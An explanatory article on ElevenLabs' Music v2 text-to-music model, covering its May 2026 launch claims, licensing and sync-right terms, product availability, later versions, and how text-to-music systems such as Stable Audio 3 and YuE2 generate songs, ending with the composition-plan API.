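# ElevenLabs Music v2: how the May 2026 music generator works, how it compares and what its licence allows

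## What ElevenLabs released in May 2026

Music v2 is a text-to-music model, which turns a written description or lyrics into a finished recording, with or without singing. ElevenLabs, an AI company that first became known for synthetic voices, released it in May 2026. Wieduwilt (2026) gives the launch date as 26 May in *ElevenLabs launches Music v2 with mid-track genre transitions and section-by-section composition*, while some other accounts give 27 May. Music v2 followed Music v1, released in August 2025, and preceded Music v2.5, released in September 2026.

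A user of such a model might type "slow country waltz, woman's voice, brushed drums", add a few verses, and get back a sound file with the singing and instruments already mixed. Other music software writes out notes for a person or a synthesizer to play, so a user can correct a wrong note in the score. A finished recording has no score to correct, so a user who dislikes one line of a song has to generate that stretch of audio again. Much of what ElevenLabs announced in May concerns better ways to regenerate part of a song. According to *Eleven Music*, ElevenLabs' documentation page for its music models, a track can last from three seconds to five minutes and comes as an MP3 or WAV file.

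ElevenLabs was founded in 2022 and opened to the public in January 2023. Its main business is speech: voice-overs, dubbing, voice cloning, and agents that hold spoken conversations in more than 30 languages. In the press release for Music v1, on 5 August 2025, chief executive and co-founder Mati Staniszewski called music "a natural progression" for an audio company and pointed to heavy demand from business customers. In February 2026 the company raised a further $500 million in a round led by Sequoia Capital, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform*.

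### The claims in the announcement

In its launch post, *Introducing Music v2*, ElevenLabs claims better vocals, instrumentation and arrangement in every genre. It says a single song can move from opera to heavy metal and back, and that the model can sustain fast rap and densely packed lyrics. According to the post, the model can also generate non-musical sound effects, such as a thunderclap, as part of the track, so users don't have to add them afterwards in an editor. ElevenLabs says the song stays musically coherent through all of this.

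ElevenLabs also claims two improvements in control. The first is better inpainting, in which the user selects part of a recording and regenerates only that part. ElevenLabs gives the example of reworking a song's bridge, the contrasting passage that often comes before the last chorus, without changing the chorus. The second is that users can build a full song section by section, from intro to verse to chorus and onward, and keep the structure continuous, which ElevenLabs contrasts with generating short clips. The company also says that lyrics, vocals and arrangements now come out more reliably in the language the user writes in. The post doesn't list the supported languages, but in its documentation ElevenLabs names English, Spanish, German and Japanese and says there are more.

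These comparisons are all with Music v1, not with competitors' models. Some of the features are also less new than they sound in the announcement. ElevenLabs calls inpainting "improved", which implies that v1 users could already regenerate a section. The company's documentation also lists Audio Reference as a new feature, though the launch post barely mentions it. It lets a user upload about 30 seconds of audio to guide the style of a new track.

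The post contains no measurements, such as listening tests, counts of misheard rap lyrics or scores by language. The early press coverage has none either. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs Music v2 promises opera-to-metal transitions without losing musical coherence* and Wieduwilt's report both repeat the company's list and report no trial of the model. They are useful for dates, availability and terms, but add no evidence about quality.

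ElevenLabs ends the announcement by saying that it built the model in partnership with artists, labels and publishers, and that the output is "cleared for commercial use", so every track is the customer's to use. In press coverage of the launch, Wieduwilt went further, writing that ElevenLabs had trained the model only on licensed data and that customers faced no restrictions on how they deployed their tracks. The Decoder also attributed the training claim to ElevenLabs, but added that commercial clearance began with the Starter plan. The launch post now on the company's site contains neither the claim that the model was trained only on licensed data nor the promise of no restrictions. In the documentation, ElevenLabs says the music is cleared for "nearly all" commercial uses and refers customers to its terms. This is significantly narrower than unrestricted use, and a business that read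 only the launch coverage could easily have missed the difference.

### Two copyrights and the sync right

A recorded song carries two separate copyrights. One covers the composition, which is the melody and words, regardless of who performs them. The other covers the sound recording, which is one particular recorded performance. A band that records a cover version makes a new sound recording of an existing composition, so it can own the recording but still needs a licence for the song.

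Songwriters usually place their compositions with a music publisher, while a record label usually controls the recording. ElevenLabs announced partners on both sides alongside Music v1. Merlin negotiates digital licences for independent labels and distributors, whose recordings make up 15% of the recorded music market by its own figure. Kobalt is a publisher that manages more than a million songs for their writers. Anyone who wants to license both the song and the recording of an existing track needs permission from both rights holders.

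The same division applies to a text-to-music model's output. A generated track is a new recording with no outside performer, but if its melody happened to match an existing song's, the owner of that composition could still object.

The sync right (short for synchronisation) is the right to set music to film or video. An advertiser that wants a known track in a commercial has to buy a sync licence from the publisher for the composition and, usually, a second licence from the label for the recording. Each owner can set its own price or refuse, and a song with four writers may have four publishers. People in film and advertising call finding these owners and getting their consent "clearance", and it can delay a production for weeks.

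This explains a promise that ElevenLabs makes to brands in its launch post but doesn't define: "No sync fees. No clearance delays." A customer who generates music for an advert pays ElevenLabs and doesn't negotiate with a publisher or label. For a company that produces dozens of short videos a month, that may matter more than whether the model can generate opera. The scope of the promise depends on the customer's plan and on which ElevenLabs product made the track.

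### Three products, two of them ready on the day

ElevenLabs offers Music v2 through three products. One of them, ElevenMusic, is an app for iOS and the web. ElevenLabs' June 2026 comparison, *ElevenMusic, ElevenCreative Music, and ElevenAPI*, describes its audience as consumers and independent artists who want to create, discover, remix and share music. A user can start from a prompt or from somebody else's track, publish the result, and earn money when others listen to or remix it. The app is therefore both a generator and a streaming service, and Music Business Worldwide reported that it opened with more than 4,000 independent and emerging artists. According to ElevenLabs' *What is ElevenMusic?*, the app requires a separate account, and ElevenCreative subscriptions do not work there.

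ElevenCreative is the company's workspace for people who make videos, adverts, podcasts and games. It includes tools for music, synthetic speech, dubbing, sound effects and video. *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative* (White, 2026) describes ElevenMusic as the place to make a finished song, and ElevenCreative as the place to make a song that forms one layer of another project. ElevenCreative users can adjust a song's length and timing to fit the project, and the tool can also score a video automatically. Users can license their tracks to one another through a marketplace.

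ElevenAPI is for developers. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another, so a video editor or a game can request music without its user visiting ElevenLabs. A week before the launch, Wieduwilt notes, Splice made a deal to put ElevenLabs' music models in three of its own music-making tools.

ElevenCreative, ElevenMusic and the API all used the same model, but ElevenLabs recommended them for different jobs. Its June comparison described tracks from ElevenCreative and the API as "cleared for commercial use", and gave personal creation and community as the main use of ElevenMusic. It directed anyone who needed music for commercial content to ElevenCreative. The launch post had not distinguished between the products in this way.

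The post also overstated the model's availability. ElevenLabs said that Music v2 powered three platforms and that the API gave developers direct access to it. Further down, it said the model was available that day in ElevenMusic and ElevenCreative but "coming soon" to ElevenAPI, with early access through its sales team. Even so, a price cut that day included the API.

About three weeks later, on 15 June 2026, ElevenLabs announced in its developer changelog, again under the title *Introducing Music v2*, that the model was available through the API. Developers could use it to generate, stream and upload music. They also got a new kind of composition plan, a structured description of a song that a program sends instead of a single written prompt. ElevenLabs still accepted plans in the older format and kept Music v1 as the API's default model, so software that relied on v1 kept working without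 changes.

### From Music v1 to Music v2.5

ElevenLabs launched its first music model in August 2025 as "Eleven Music", in two words, and still uses that name for the models in its documentation. The app is called "ElevenMusic", in one word. Music Business Worldwide confuses the two when it traces the app back to the August 2025 announcement, which was about the model.

Music v1 reached developers faster than Music v2 did. ElevenLabs released v1 on 5 August 2025 and opened its API to all paying users on 20 August, according to the company's *Changelog* (2025). The ElevenMusic app arrived in Apple's App Store on 1 April 2026, less than two months before Music v2 came out in May, and the platform launched more widely at the end of April.

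ElevenLabs added Composer to the app on 25 August 2026 and Muse on 27 August. With Composer, a user can regenerate a single section, compare several takes, and swap, double or extend sections. With Muse, a conversational co-writer, the user talks through an idea and ends up with a finished track. As of November 2026, according to White, both were available only in ElevenMusic, so a brand working in ElevenCreative had the same family of models but not these tools.

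Music v2.5 came out on 11 September 2026, three and a half months after v2. *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet* (Mulliner, 2026) describes richer melodies, more natural-sounding instruments and songs with more layers. The ElevenLabs documentation adds that v2.5 follows prompts more closely. The controls (composition plans, inpainting and Audio Reference) work as they did in v2. As in May, the company published no measurements with the announcement, so it is hard to judge from it how much the model improved. With the release, ElevenLabs also began letting app users download lossless copies of their tracks, up to a limit that depends on their plan. ElevenLabs blocks downloads of tracks that reference other artists' songs.

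One day earlier, on 10 September, ElevenLabs (2026) had announced a licensing and product agreement with Universal Music Group, its first with a major label. Mulliner states that the agreement is separate from the model, ruling out Universal's catalogue as the source of v2.5's better sound despite the timing. The agreement's first product is planned as a different platform where fans will remix songs by artists who choose to take part. It was still in development at the time of the announcement.

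Music v2.5 became the default in ElevenMusic for songs that start from either a prompt or a reference track. Music v2 stayed available in ElevenMusic, ElevenCreative and the API, and developers can now select v2.5 through the API as well. ElevenLabs will remove Music v1 on 31 January 2027 and tells developers who still use it to move to v2.5.

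## How a text-to-music model produces a song

ElevenLabs has disclosed almost nothing about how Music v2 works. Its launch post and documentation don't give the model's architecture, size, training method or amount of training music. The company doesn't appear to have released a technical paper or a model card (the fact sheet that many developers publish with a model). The closest thing to a technical clue is from an investor, Sequoia Capital, whose *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski* credits the company's speech technology to transformers and diffusion models. That remark is about speech, and most current audio generators use one or both of these designs, so it reveals little about Music v2.

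The company has said slightly more about where the training music came from. Pulse 2.0's *ElevenLabs Introduces Music v2 With Advanced Genre Switching* quotes its launch claim of using only licensed data, and The Decoder reported that some of it came through the music company Believe. Neither gives an amount. California's AB 2013 gave developers until 1 January 2026 to post details such as the sources and owners of their data, the number of data points and whether the data includes copyrighted material, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). The *CA AB 2013 Disclosure* from Suno, a rival music generator, lists more than 100 million audio files with accompanying text. ElevenLabs doesn't seem to have posted a comparable figure for Music v2.

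Other developers have published far more than ElevenLabs. Technical reports from 2026 on ACE-Step 1.5, Stable Audio 3, StepAudio 3 Music and YuE2 describe how each system turns text into a recording, often with equations. Music v2 may or may not resemble any of these systems.

### Shortening the recording

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements. At 44.1 kHz, each stereo channel has 44,100 measurements a second, so a three-minute song contains 180 × 44,100 × 2 = 15,876,000 numbers. Individual measurements reveal very little of the music because musical patterns span so many of them. In each channel, a single beat at 120 beats per minute lasts half a second, or 22,050 measurements, and a chorus that returns after a minute does so more than 2.6 million measurements later.

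Long sequences also take a lot of computation. A transformer, the type of network behind most language and music models, compares every position in a sequence with every other, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation for these comparisons. Developers therefore compress recordings into shorter sequences and have the model generate those.

They do this with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder converts a recording into a much shorter sequence of numbers, called latents, and the decoder rebuilds the sound from them. Training adjusts both networks until the rebuilt recording sounds close to the original. The encoder described in *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) turns each second of 48 kHz stereo into 25 steps of 64 numbers, or 4,500 steps for a three-minute song. Gong and colleagues call this 1,920-fold compression, which is the reduction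 in time steps alone. Because each step holds 64 numbers, the total amount of numbers falls by a factor of 60.

The encoder in Stability AI's latest audio model, *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026), produces fewer than 11 steps a second but puts 256 numbers in each. A three-minute song takes 1,938 steps, fewer than half as many as in ACE-Step 1.5, but about 70% more numbers in total. Evans and colleagues kept the sequences short so that their smaller models could run on ordinary computers.

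They also trained the autoencoder to do more than reconstruct audio accurately. Simple predictors had to be able to recover the pitches and the left-right balance from the latents, and a small generator trained alongside the encoder pushed it towards latents that are easy to generate. Latents that preserve every detail of a recording can be hard to generate, because the generator has to get all of those details right.

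Some systems compress the music further by replacing each step with a token, one entry from a fixed list called a codebook. *YuE2* (Yuan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a codebook of 32,768 entries and 25 tokens a second. Each token carries 15 bits, so a second of music takes 375 bits, compared with about 1.4 million on a CD, and a three-minute song takes roughly eight kilobytes.

| System | Steps a second | Each step holds | Steps in three minutes |
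|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-Step 1.5 (latents) | 25 | 64 numbers | 4,500 |
| Stable Audio 3 (latents) | about 10.8 | 256 numbers | 1,938 |
| YuE2 (tokens) | 25 | one of 32,768 codes | 4,500 |
| StepAudio 3 Music (tokens) | 50 | one of 65,536 codes | 9,000 |

Compressing music into so few bits loses information. Yuan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the music representation immediately before and after this step. Genre classification accuracy dropped from 84% to 66%, while the beat-tracking score dropped only from 90 to 86. The tokens preserve a song's beat much better than the qualities that mark its genre, so a later stage has to supply the missing information.

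### Predicting one token at a time

Once a song is a string of tokens, a model can write it the way a language model writes text. If $m_1, \dots, m_T$ are the tokens and $c$ stands for the prompt and lyrics, the model splits the probability of the whole song into a chain of smaller predictions:

$$p_\theta(m_1,\dots,m_T \mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(m_t \mid c,\, m_{<t})$$

Here $m_{<t}$ means all the tokens before step $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In training, the model receives real songs and has to predict each next token. The objective is to minimise the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one:

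$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(m_t \mid c,\, m_{<t})$$

A probability of 0.5 for the correct token costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most.

To generate a song, the program computes a probability for every entry in the codebook, draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. At 50 tokens per second of audio, a three-minute song takes 9,000 rounds. Because the draws are random, the same prompt gives a different song each time. The program doesn't go back to change earlier tokens, so if it draws an awkward one in the first verse, the rest of the song has to follow from it.

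Music models differ in how many codebooks they use. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a single codebook with stacks of several, each encoding what the previous ones missed, in *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report*. The stacked codebooks reproduced recordings more accurately. The single codebook was easier for the language model to predict and gave more stable musical development over a long song, so they chose it and doubled the rate from 25 tokens a second to 50. MiniMax Music 3, another 2026 model, uses eight codebooks.

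A second network turns the tokens into sound. In StepAudio 3 Music, it works in 30-second chunks and receives the last two seconds of the previous chunk to smooth the joins. Two seconds is long enough to continue a ringing cymbal but not to include a chorus melody from a minute earlier, so only the tokens can keep the song consistent over longer spans. Feng and colleagues tried enlarging this network from 0.9 billion parameters to 4 and 8 billion and saw no consistent gain. The larger versions couldn't restore details of the original recording that the tokens had left out.

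### Turning noise into music

Diffusion models instead start with random noise as long as the whole song and refine all of it together. For Stable Audio 3, Evans and colleagues use flow matching, a version of diffusion with fairly simple mathematics.

Let $x_0$ be the latents of a real song and $\epsilon$ a block of random numbers of the same size. Training mixes the two in a proportion set by $t$, which runs from 0 to 1:

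$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ this is the clean song, at $t=1$ it is pure noise, and in between it is a blend. As $t$ increases, $x_t$ moves in a straight line from song to noise at a constant velocity of $\epsilon-x_0$. The network receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the prompt $c$, and has to estimate that velocity. Its loss is the squared error, averaged over songs, noise and values of $t$:

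$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(\epsilon-x_0)\big\|^2$$

Generation runs the process backwards, with no song to start from:

1. Fill $x_1$ with random noise and set $t=1$.
2. Ask the network for the velocity $v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$.
3. Take a small step of size $\Delta$ towards the music: $x_{t-\Delta}=x_t-\Delta\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $t=0$, then pass the result through the autoencoder's decoder.

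The model works in many small steps because the network's estimate is imperfect. With a perfect estimate, one big step would be enough, because $x_t-t(\epsilon-x_0)$ equals $x_0$ exactly. But many different songs could lie behind the same noisy blend, and the network minimises its squared error by outputting their average. Starting from pure noise, its first estimate is a blurred average of every possible slow country waltz. A small step towards that average rules out some of the candidates, so the next estimate averages over fewer songs and is less blurred. The basic version of Stable Audio 3 needs 50 to 100 steps.

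Evans and colleagues cut this to eight steps with two further rounds of training. In the first, a copy of the model learns to jump from any point on the original's path straight to the end. The copy is fast, but its output lacks fine detail because the copy still learns from a squared error. In the second, another network compares generated music with real recordings that have the same prompt, and the copy learns to make its output score as more realistic than the real recording. The finished model alternates between estimating the clean song and adding back a smaller dose of fresh noise, which lets it correct a bad early estimate. The medium-sized model takes about 1.3 seconds on a data-centre chip and can make tracks of more than six minutes. Gong and colleagues cut ACE-Step 1.5 from 50 steps to eight in a similar way, and report making a four-minute track in about one second.

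A diffusion model refines all parts of the song at once, so the introduction can adapt to the ending, whereas a token model writes the introduction before any ending exists. However, a token model can stop when the song is over, but a diffusion model must be given the length before it starts. Many recent systems combine the two, using a language model for the order of events and a diffusion model for the sound. ACE-Step 1.5, StepAudio 3 Music and YuE2 do this, while Stable Audio 3 uses diffusion alone.

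### Steering with text and duration

A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. In Stable Audio 3, the list has 256 places, and the system cuts off longer prompts to fit. At each layer, the network uses an operation called cross-attention to compute how relevant each vector is to each step of the music, then feeds that step a mixture of the vectors weighted by relevance. In training, the network learns to connect a phrase like "brushed drums" with a particular sound.

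Prompting only works for words that appeared in the training descriptions. Few recordings come with a useful description, so Gong and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe five million audio samples, trained their own captioning model on those descriptions, and used it to label all 27 million samples in their collection. Musical qualities that the captioning model couldn't detect or describe are hard to request in a prompt.

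Stable Audio 3 feeds the requested number of seconds into the network alongside the prompt and also uses it to set the size of the block of noise. For a three-minute track, the program allocates 2,003 steps, of which 1,938 are for the music and 65 are for about six seconds of silence at the end, which it can trim off. Without that silence, tracks can break off with an audible fault at the end.

A model trained this way often follows the prompt too loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance. During training, the developers blank out the prompt for a small share of examples (10% in Stable Audio 3), so that the same network learns to generate both with and without instructions. At each step of generation, the program then makes both estimates and exaggerates the difference:

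$$\hat v=v_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,\big[v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-v_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the blank prompt and $w$ for the guidance scale. With $w=0$ the prompt has no effect, and with $w=1$ the formula gives the ordinary estimate. Evans and colleagues tested the basic version of Stable Audio 3 with $w=7$, which moves the estimate seven times as far in the prompt's direction as $w=1$ does. Too high a scale tends to make the results less varied and less natural. Guidance also doubles the computation, because each step needs two passes through the network. The eight-step version of Stable Audio 3 needs only one pass per step, because it was trained on the basic model's guided output and its parameters already include the effect.

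The same method works for token models, which apply the formula to the scores of the candidate tokens. Yuan and colleagues blanked out the style text, the lyrics or both while training YuE2, so the model can also generate music when one of them is missing.

### Why sung words are difficult

Stable Audio 3 makes only instrumental music and sound effects. Singing adds a timing problem, because lyrics give the order of the words but not when each one starts. A singer may hold one syllable for four seconds, then fit the next six into a single second. A model that generates singing has to work out this timing while also producing a melody, a voice and an accompaniment that partly masks the voice.

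Fast rap leaves little room for error. If the rap runs at eight syllables a second, a system with 25 steps a second has about three steps for each syllable. If it skips a syllable, it has to catch up or drop a word, and a listener following the lyrics will notice.

Gong and colleagues addressed timing with a separate lyric encoder and a reward during training. Cross-attention produces a map of how strongly each piece of the lyrics connects with each moment of the audio. In a well-sung track, the strong connections form a diagonal line. The reward measures whether every piece of the lyrics connects strongly somewhere, whether the connections move forward in time, and whether they stay strong along the whole line. The team reports a correlation of more than 95% between this measure and human judgements of how well the lyrics match the singing. But their published comparison with other models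 used a version without the reward training, so it doesn't show how much the reward improves the songs.

Pronunciation is a separate problem in languages with few training examples. For scripts such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, Gong and colleagues converted half of the lyrics into Roman letters during training, so that similar sounds in different languages shared a spelling. Errors are still common across the field. Yuan and colleagues ran speech recognition on songs from more than a dozen systems and found that between about 6% and 36% of the speech sounds were wrong, depending on the system, even though they kept only the clearer of two attempts at each song. Some of those errors come from the speech recogniser, because the instruments make the words harder to recognise.

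### Why long songs and sudden changes are difficult

Music repeats itself far more than prose, and a model can repeat a passage only if it still has access to it. *How Far Back Should a Transformer Look* (2026) tests this with small models of written music. By the paper's measure, about half of the material in real pieces recurs, a score of 0.50. Models that could look back at most 48 tokens produced almost no repeated passages, and one type scored no higher than 0.01. At 96 tokens, only one of three token models that differed just in their random starting point learned to copy earlier passages. With longer contexts, the type that had scored 0.01 reached 0.35.

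Current song generators can look back much further. YuE2 has room for 24,576 positions, enough for a whole song, and ACE-Step 1.5 alternates layers that look only at nearby sound with layers that cover the entire track. But access to the first verse doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision* (2026) describes a language model that was trained on examples to write music in notation and then asked for specific forms. Asked for AABB, two different units that each appear twice in a row, it met all the requirements in 77% of cases. Asked for ABAB, where the same two units alternate, it succeeded in only 33%, and in 26 of 43 attempts it wrote four identical units. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised success on ABAB to 79%. Verse-chorus songs alternate in the same way, so a model trained only on examples can end up repeating what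 came last, which is easier.

A sudden change of style, such as a jump from opera to heavy metal, conflicts with what models learn to do, which is to make each moment fit the moments around it. Most training songs also stay in one genre, and the prompt usually describes the track as a whole, so "opera, then metal" doesn't specify when to switch.

*Live Music Models* (2025) tested the effect of changing the prompt over time, using Magenta RT, a model that plays continuously while a user alters the prompt. The prompt moved from one style description to another in six steps over 60 seconds. The music followed the new description but kept elements of the old one, because the model also conditions on the audio it has just produced. The paper presents this as a strength, which it probably is in a live performance, but it is a drawback for a hard cut between genres.

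Another option is to make two pieces and join them. *JenBridge* (2026), a system that writes soundtracks for videos, offers four kinds of join: a straight cut, a silence, a fade, and a newly generated bridge whose prompt blends the two neighbouring prompts. A language model picks one for each change of scene. Joining allows the switch to happen at an exact time, but the track may sound like two pieces of music unless they share a melody or rhythm.

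### YuE2: a score before the sound

In most of these systems, the melody and chords exist only as patterns in latents or tokens, so nobody can read the composition. YuE2, which a team led from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology released in September 2026, first writes a score and then generates audio from it.

The score is in ABC notation, which represents music in plain text. The line `M:3/4` means three beats to the bar, `L:1/4` sets the basic note length to one beat, and `K:G` sets the key of G major. `"G" G2 B | "D7" A3 |` is two bars of melody with a chord named for each. YuE2's scores also label the sections and separate the vocal melody from the instrumental one. Because the score is text, the network can generate it much as it would generate a sentence.

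Generation then has three stages. YuE2 writes the score $s$, predicts the music tokens $c$ at 25 a second, and uses flow matching to produce the latents $z$, which a decoder turns into 48 kHz stereo. With $y$ for the style text and lyrics, the formula is:

$$p_\theta(s,c,z\mid y)=p_\theta(s,c\mid y)\;p_\theta(z\mid y,s,c)$$

One network of about 3.6 billion parameters does all three. When it writes the score and tokens, it can use only what comes earlier in the sequence. When it makes the latents, it can use the complete score, all the tokens, and the audio before and after each point. Training combines token prediction, with a weight of 0.25, and flow matching, with a weight of 1.

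Recordings rarely come with matching scores, so Yuan and colleagues built a transcription program, SheetSage2, and used it to write scores for about 346,000 hours of training music. YuE2 can therefore plan only what SheetSage2 can transcribe. SheetSage2 handles five time signatures, none with five or seven beats to the bar. It also rounds positions to the nearest quarter of a beat, so it can only approximate a triplet in an ordinary 4/4 song.

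To test whether planning helps, Yuan and colleagues used the same trained model to generate songs from 192 prompts, both with and without a score. Experts who didn't know which was which preferred the planned song in 49.3% of 211 judgements and the unplanned one in 34.6%, and the rest were ties. On chord progressions, they preferred the planned song by 39% to 21%. This is good evidence that planning helps moderately.

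The finished recordings also follow their scores closely. Yuan and colleagues transcribed the generated audio, had musicians correct the transcriptions, and compared them with the original scores. The melodies had a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. The similarity was only 0.22 between a score and a different song made from the same prompt and lyrics, so those alone don't explain the match. StepAudio 3 Music can also write an ABC plan, but Feng and colleagues don't establish how closely its audio follows the notes. ACE-Step 1.5 plans tempo, key, duration and structure but doesn't write out a melody.

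Because YuE2 generates a song in separate stages, researchers can test where the song gets its style. Yu, Ma and Xia (2026), in *Music Circuit*, generated songs from the same lyrics in five styles, including metal, funk and country, and supplied the style text at some stages but not others. About three quarters of the effect on style came from the score stage, before any sound existed. They also found that the network's internal representation of a style keeps changing as the score goes on. They combined these changing patterns into one signal and added it at every step of the score, with a similar signal during the token stage. An automatic judge classified 133 of the 150 resulting songs as the intended style, compared with 113 for an ordinary style prompt and 34 with no style instruction.

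Yu and colleagues changed the style of whole songs, so their result is only indirect evidence about changing style mid-song. It suggests that moving from opera to metal takes new rhythms, harmonies and melodic shapes as well as new instruments. A test by Yuan and colleagues also suggests this. They had YuE2 perform existing songs in contrasting styles, and the match to the requested style averaged 4.27 out of 5 when the model had to keep the original score and 4.84 when it had no score to follow. But without the score, the result was no longer recognisable as the same song.

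The user can also correct a readable score. In another test, Yuan and colleagues rewrote up to four bars of melody in the first chorus and generated each song again. The new recordings matched the revised notes 84% of the time and kept about 93% of the melody elsewhere. But YuE2 regenerates the entire song after every edit, so the voice and the playing can change even in bars the user left alone. Stable Audio 3 and ACE-Step 1.5 avoid this by masking the audio to keep and regenerating only the rest, but the user then has no score for specifying the new notes.

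## Writing a song as a sequence of sections

The most precise written instruction Music v2 accepts is a composition plan, which lists a song's sections in order and gives each one a length, a style and any lyrics. A user can set when the chorus starts and which instruments play in it, but not which notes they play. Music v2 has no readable score like YuE2's.

The alternative is an ordinary written prompt. According to ElevenLabs' *Composition plans*, a program that calls the API must send exactly one of the two.

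### From a prompt to a plan

Both methods use a plan. When someone sends only a prompt, ElevenLabs' software creates the plan from it. Developers can retrieve that plan along with the finished track, according to ElevenLabs' *Music quickstart*.

ElevenLabs gives the example of a ten-second electronic track for a fast video game scene. The prompt asks for synth arpeggios, punchy drums, distorted bass and rising tension. The resulting plan has three chunks: a three-second intro, a four-second "peak drop" with the full drums and bass, and a three-second "final burst". It also includes details that weren't in the prompt, such as snare rolls in the last chunk and no soft pads in the first.

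ElevenLabs' *Best practices* lists five things a prompt should specify: genre, mood, instruments, tempo and production era. If the user omits one, the model chooses the most statistically likely option, so a request for an "upbeat electronic track" tends to produce an average one.

Developers can also request a plan without any audio, correct it and then generate the song. Requesting the plan costs no credits (the units ElevenLabs charges in), according to ElevenLabs' *Create composition plan*. The prompt can be up to 4,100 characters long, and the developer can supply an older plan as a starting point. If the prompt asked for a change of genre and the plan has no chunk for it, the developer can add one before paying for audio. The developer has to name v2 or v2.5 in the request, because otherwise the plan comes back in the v1 format, which the newer models reject.

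ElevenCreative users can do much of this without code. ElevenLabs' product guide, *Music*, describes an editor where each section has a text box, an adjustable length and lists of styles to include and exclude. ElevenLabs suggests starting with about 30 seconds and adding sections one at a time.

### What changed from Music v1

A v1 plan had one set of styles for the whole song, and each section also had its own styles, length and lyrics.

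ElevenLabs hasn't explained how v1 combined the two levels, but *SegTune* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do it. Its song generator takes one prompt for the whole song and another for each section. It converts each prompt into a vector, then attaches the song's vector to every time step and each section's vector only to the steps inside that section. At 21.5 steps a second, a 16-second verse has 344 steps, all carrying the same two vectors. The network learned from songs with descriptions at both levels, so the song prompt can keep the singer and genre steady while the section prompts change the instruments or energy.

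ElevenLabs removed the whole-song level in v2, so the first chunk now sets the styles that used to be global. The current guide and an earlier version of ElevenLabs' *Composition plans* use the same sample pop song. In the v1 plan, "upbeat pop", "120 BPM" and "C major" are styles for the whole song. In the v2 plan, they appear only in the first verse's list, and later chunks list only what changes, such as "bass joins in".

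| | Music v1 plan | Music v2 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Overall genre and tone | Separate global styles | Styles of the first chunk |
| Lyrics | Only words and sounds to sing or speak | Words, sounds and short directions together |
| Section lengths | Strict by default, but the user could relax them | Always strict |
| Fit between sections | No setting | Context adherence |

V2's strict section lengths may reduce quality. On v1, developers could let the model adjust the length of each section while keeping the total the same. ElevenLabs' *Compose music*, the API reference from before v2, describes this as generally improving quality. In its changelog of 22 June 2026, ElevenLabs stated that v2 always enforces section lengths and ignores that setting. It hasn't said whether v2 loses any quality as a result. If a v2 section sounds rushed, the user has to lengthen it or cut some words.

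### What goes into a chunk

A v2 plan is an ordered list of chunks. Some chunks can be slices of stored audio that stay unchanged, but most are instructions for new music, each with five main fields.

The text field holds everything that belongs at a particular point in the section. Its punctuation tells the model what to do with each part:

- `[Chorus]`, in square brackets, names the section.
- Plain lines are lyrics.
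- `(ooh)`, in round brackets, is a vocal sound to sing.
- `{guitar solo}`, in curly braces, is a direction that the singer shouldn't sing.

Scenario's *ElevenLabs Music v2*, a guide from a media-generation platform that hosts the model, warns that the model will sing any arrangement notes written as plain text. ElevenLabs makes this mistake in its own guide for AI coding assistants, also titled *Music*. In an example for an orchestral piece, it sets the opening chunk's text to the section name followed by "Quiet strings rising", without braces, which makes the phrase a lyric under the company's own rules. The rules are different for ElevenCreative, whose guide tells users to put instrumental directions in square brackets.

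The duration field gives the chunk's length in milliseconds, so 16,000 means 16 seconds.

Positive styles describe what the whole chunk should sound like, including genre, instruments, voice, tempo and key. ElevenLabs recommends specific phrases, such as "gentle percussion with brushed snare". A short event, such as a guitar solo between two lines, goes in braces in the text instead.

Negative styles describe what to leave out. ElevenLabs advises using them freely but doesn't explain how they work. In SegTune, they add a third estimate to classifier-free guidance. Besides the estimates with no prompt, $v_\varnothing$, and with the wanted description, $v_c$, the network makes one for the unwanted description, $v_n$:

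$$\hat v=v_\varnothing+w\,(v_c-v_\varnothing)-w_n\,(v_n-v_\varnothing)$$

Wang and colleagues set $w=3$ and $w_n=1$, so each step moves three units towards the wanted music and one unit away from the unwanted music. If the negative prompt is "a cappella", the subtraction pushes the song away from unaccompanied singing and towards including instruments.

Context adherence controls how closely a chunk follows the chunks around it. According to ElevenLabs' *Music inpainting*, high (the default) keeps the chunk consistent with its neighbours, low lets it differ from them, and medium is between the two. ElevenLabs hasn't disclosed how the setting works inside the model.

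*Segment-Factorized Full-Song Generation on Symbolic Piano Music* (2025) describes a model that writes a piano piece one section at a time. For each new section, it uses the nearest finished sections before and after it, an earlier section with the same label, a "seed" section that contains the main idea, and a rough summary of everything written so far. If Music v2 works similarly, context adherence would control how strongly the neighbouring sections influence the new one, and the first chunk would act as the seed.

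### How long a song can be

| Limit | Value |
|---|---|
| Chunks in a plan | 30 |
| Length of each chunk | 3 to 120 seconds |
| Length of the song | 3 seconds to 10 minutes |
| Styles in each chunk | 50 positive and 50 negative |
| Lyrics in each chunk | 30 lines of 200 characters |
| All text in each chunk | 6,132 characters |

Five chunks of the maximum length reach the ten-minute limit, and a ten-minute song with all 30 chunks averages 20 seconds per chunk. The text limit for each chunk is exactly enough for the largest possible v1 section: 6,000 characters of lyrics, 30 line breaks, a 100-character name and two brackets. ElevenLabs probably chose it so that any v1 section would fit into a v2 chunk.

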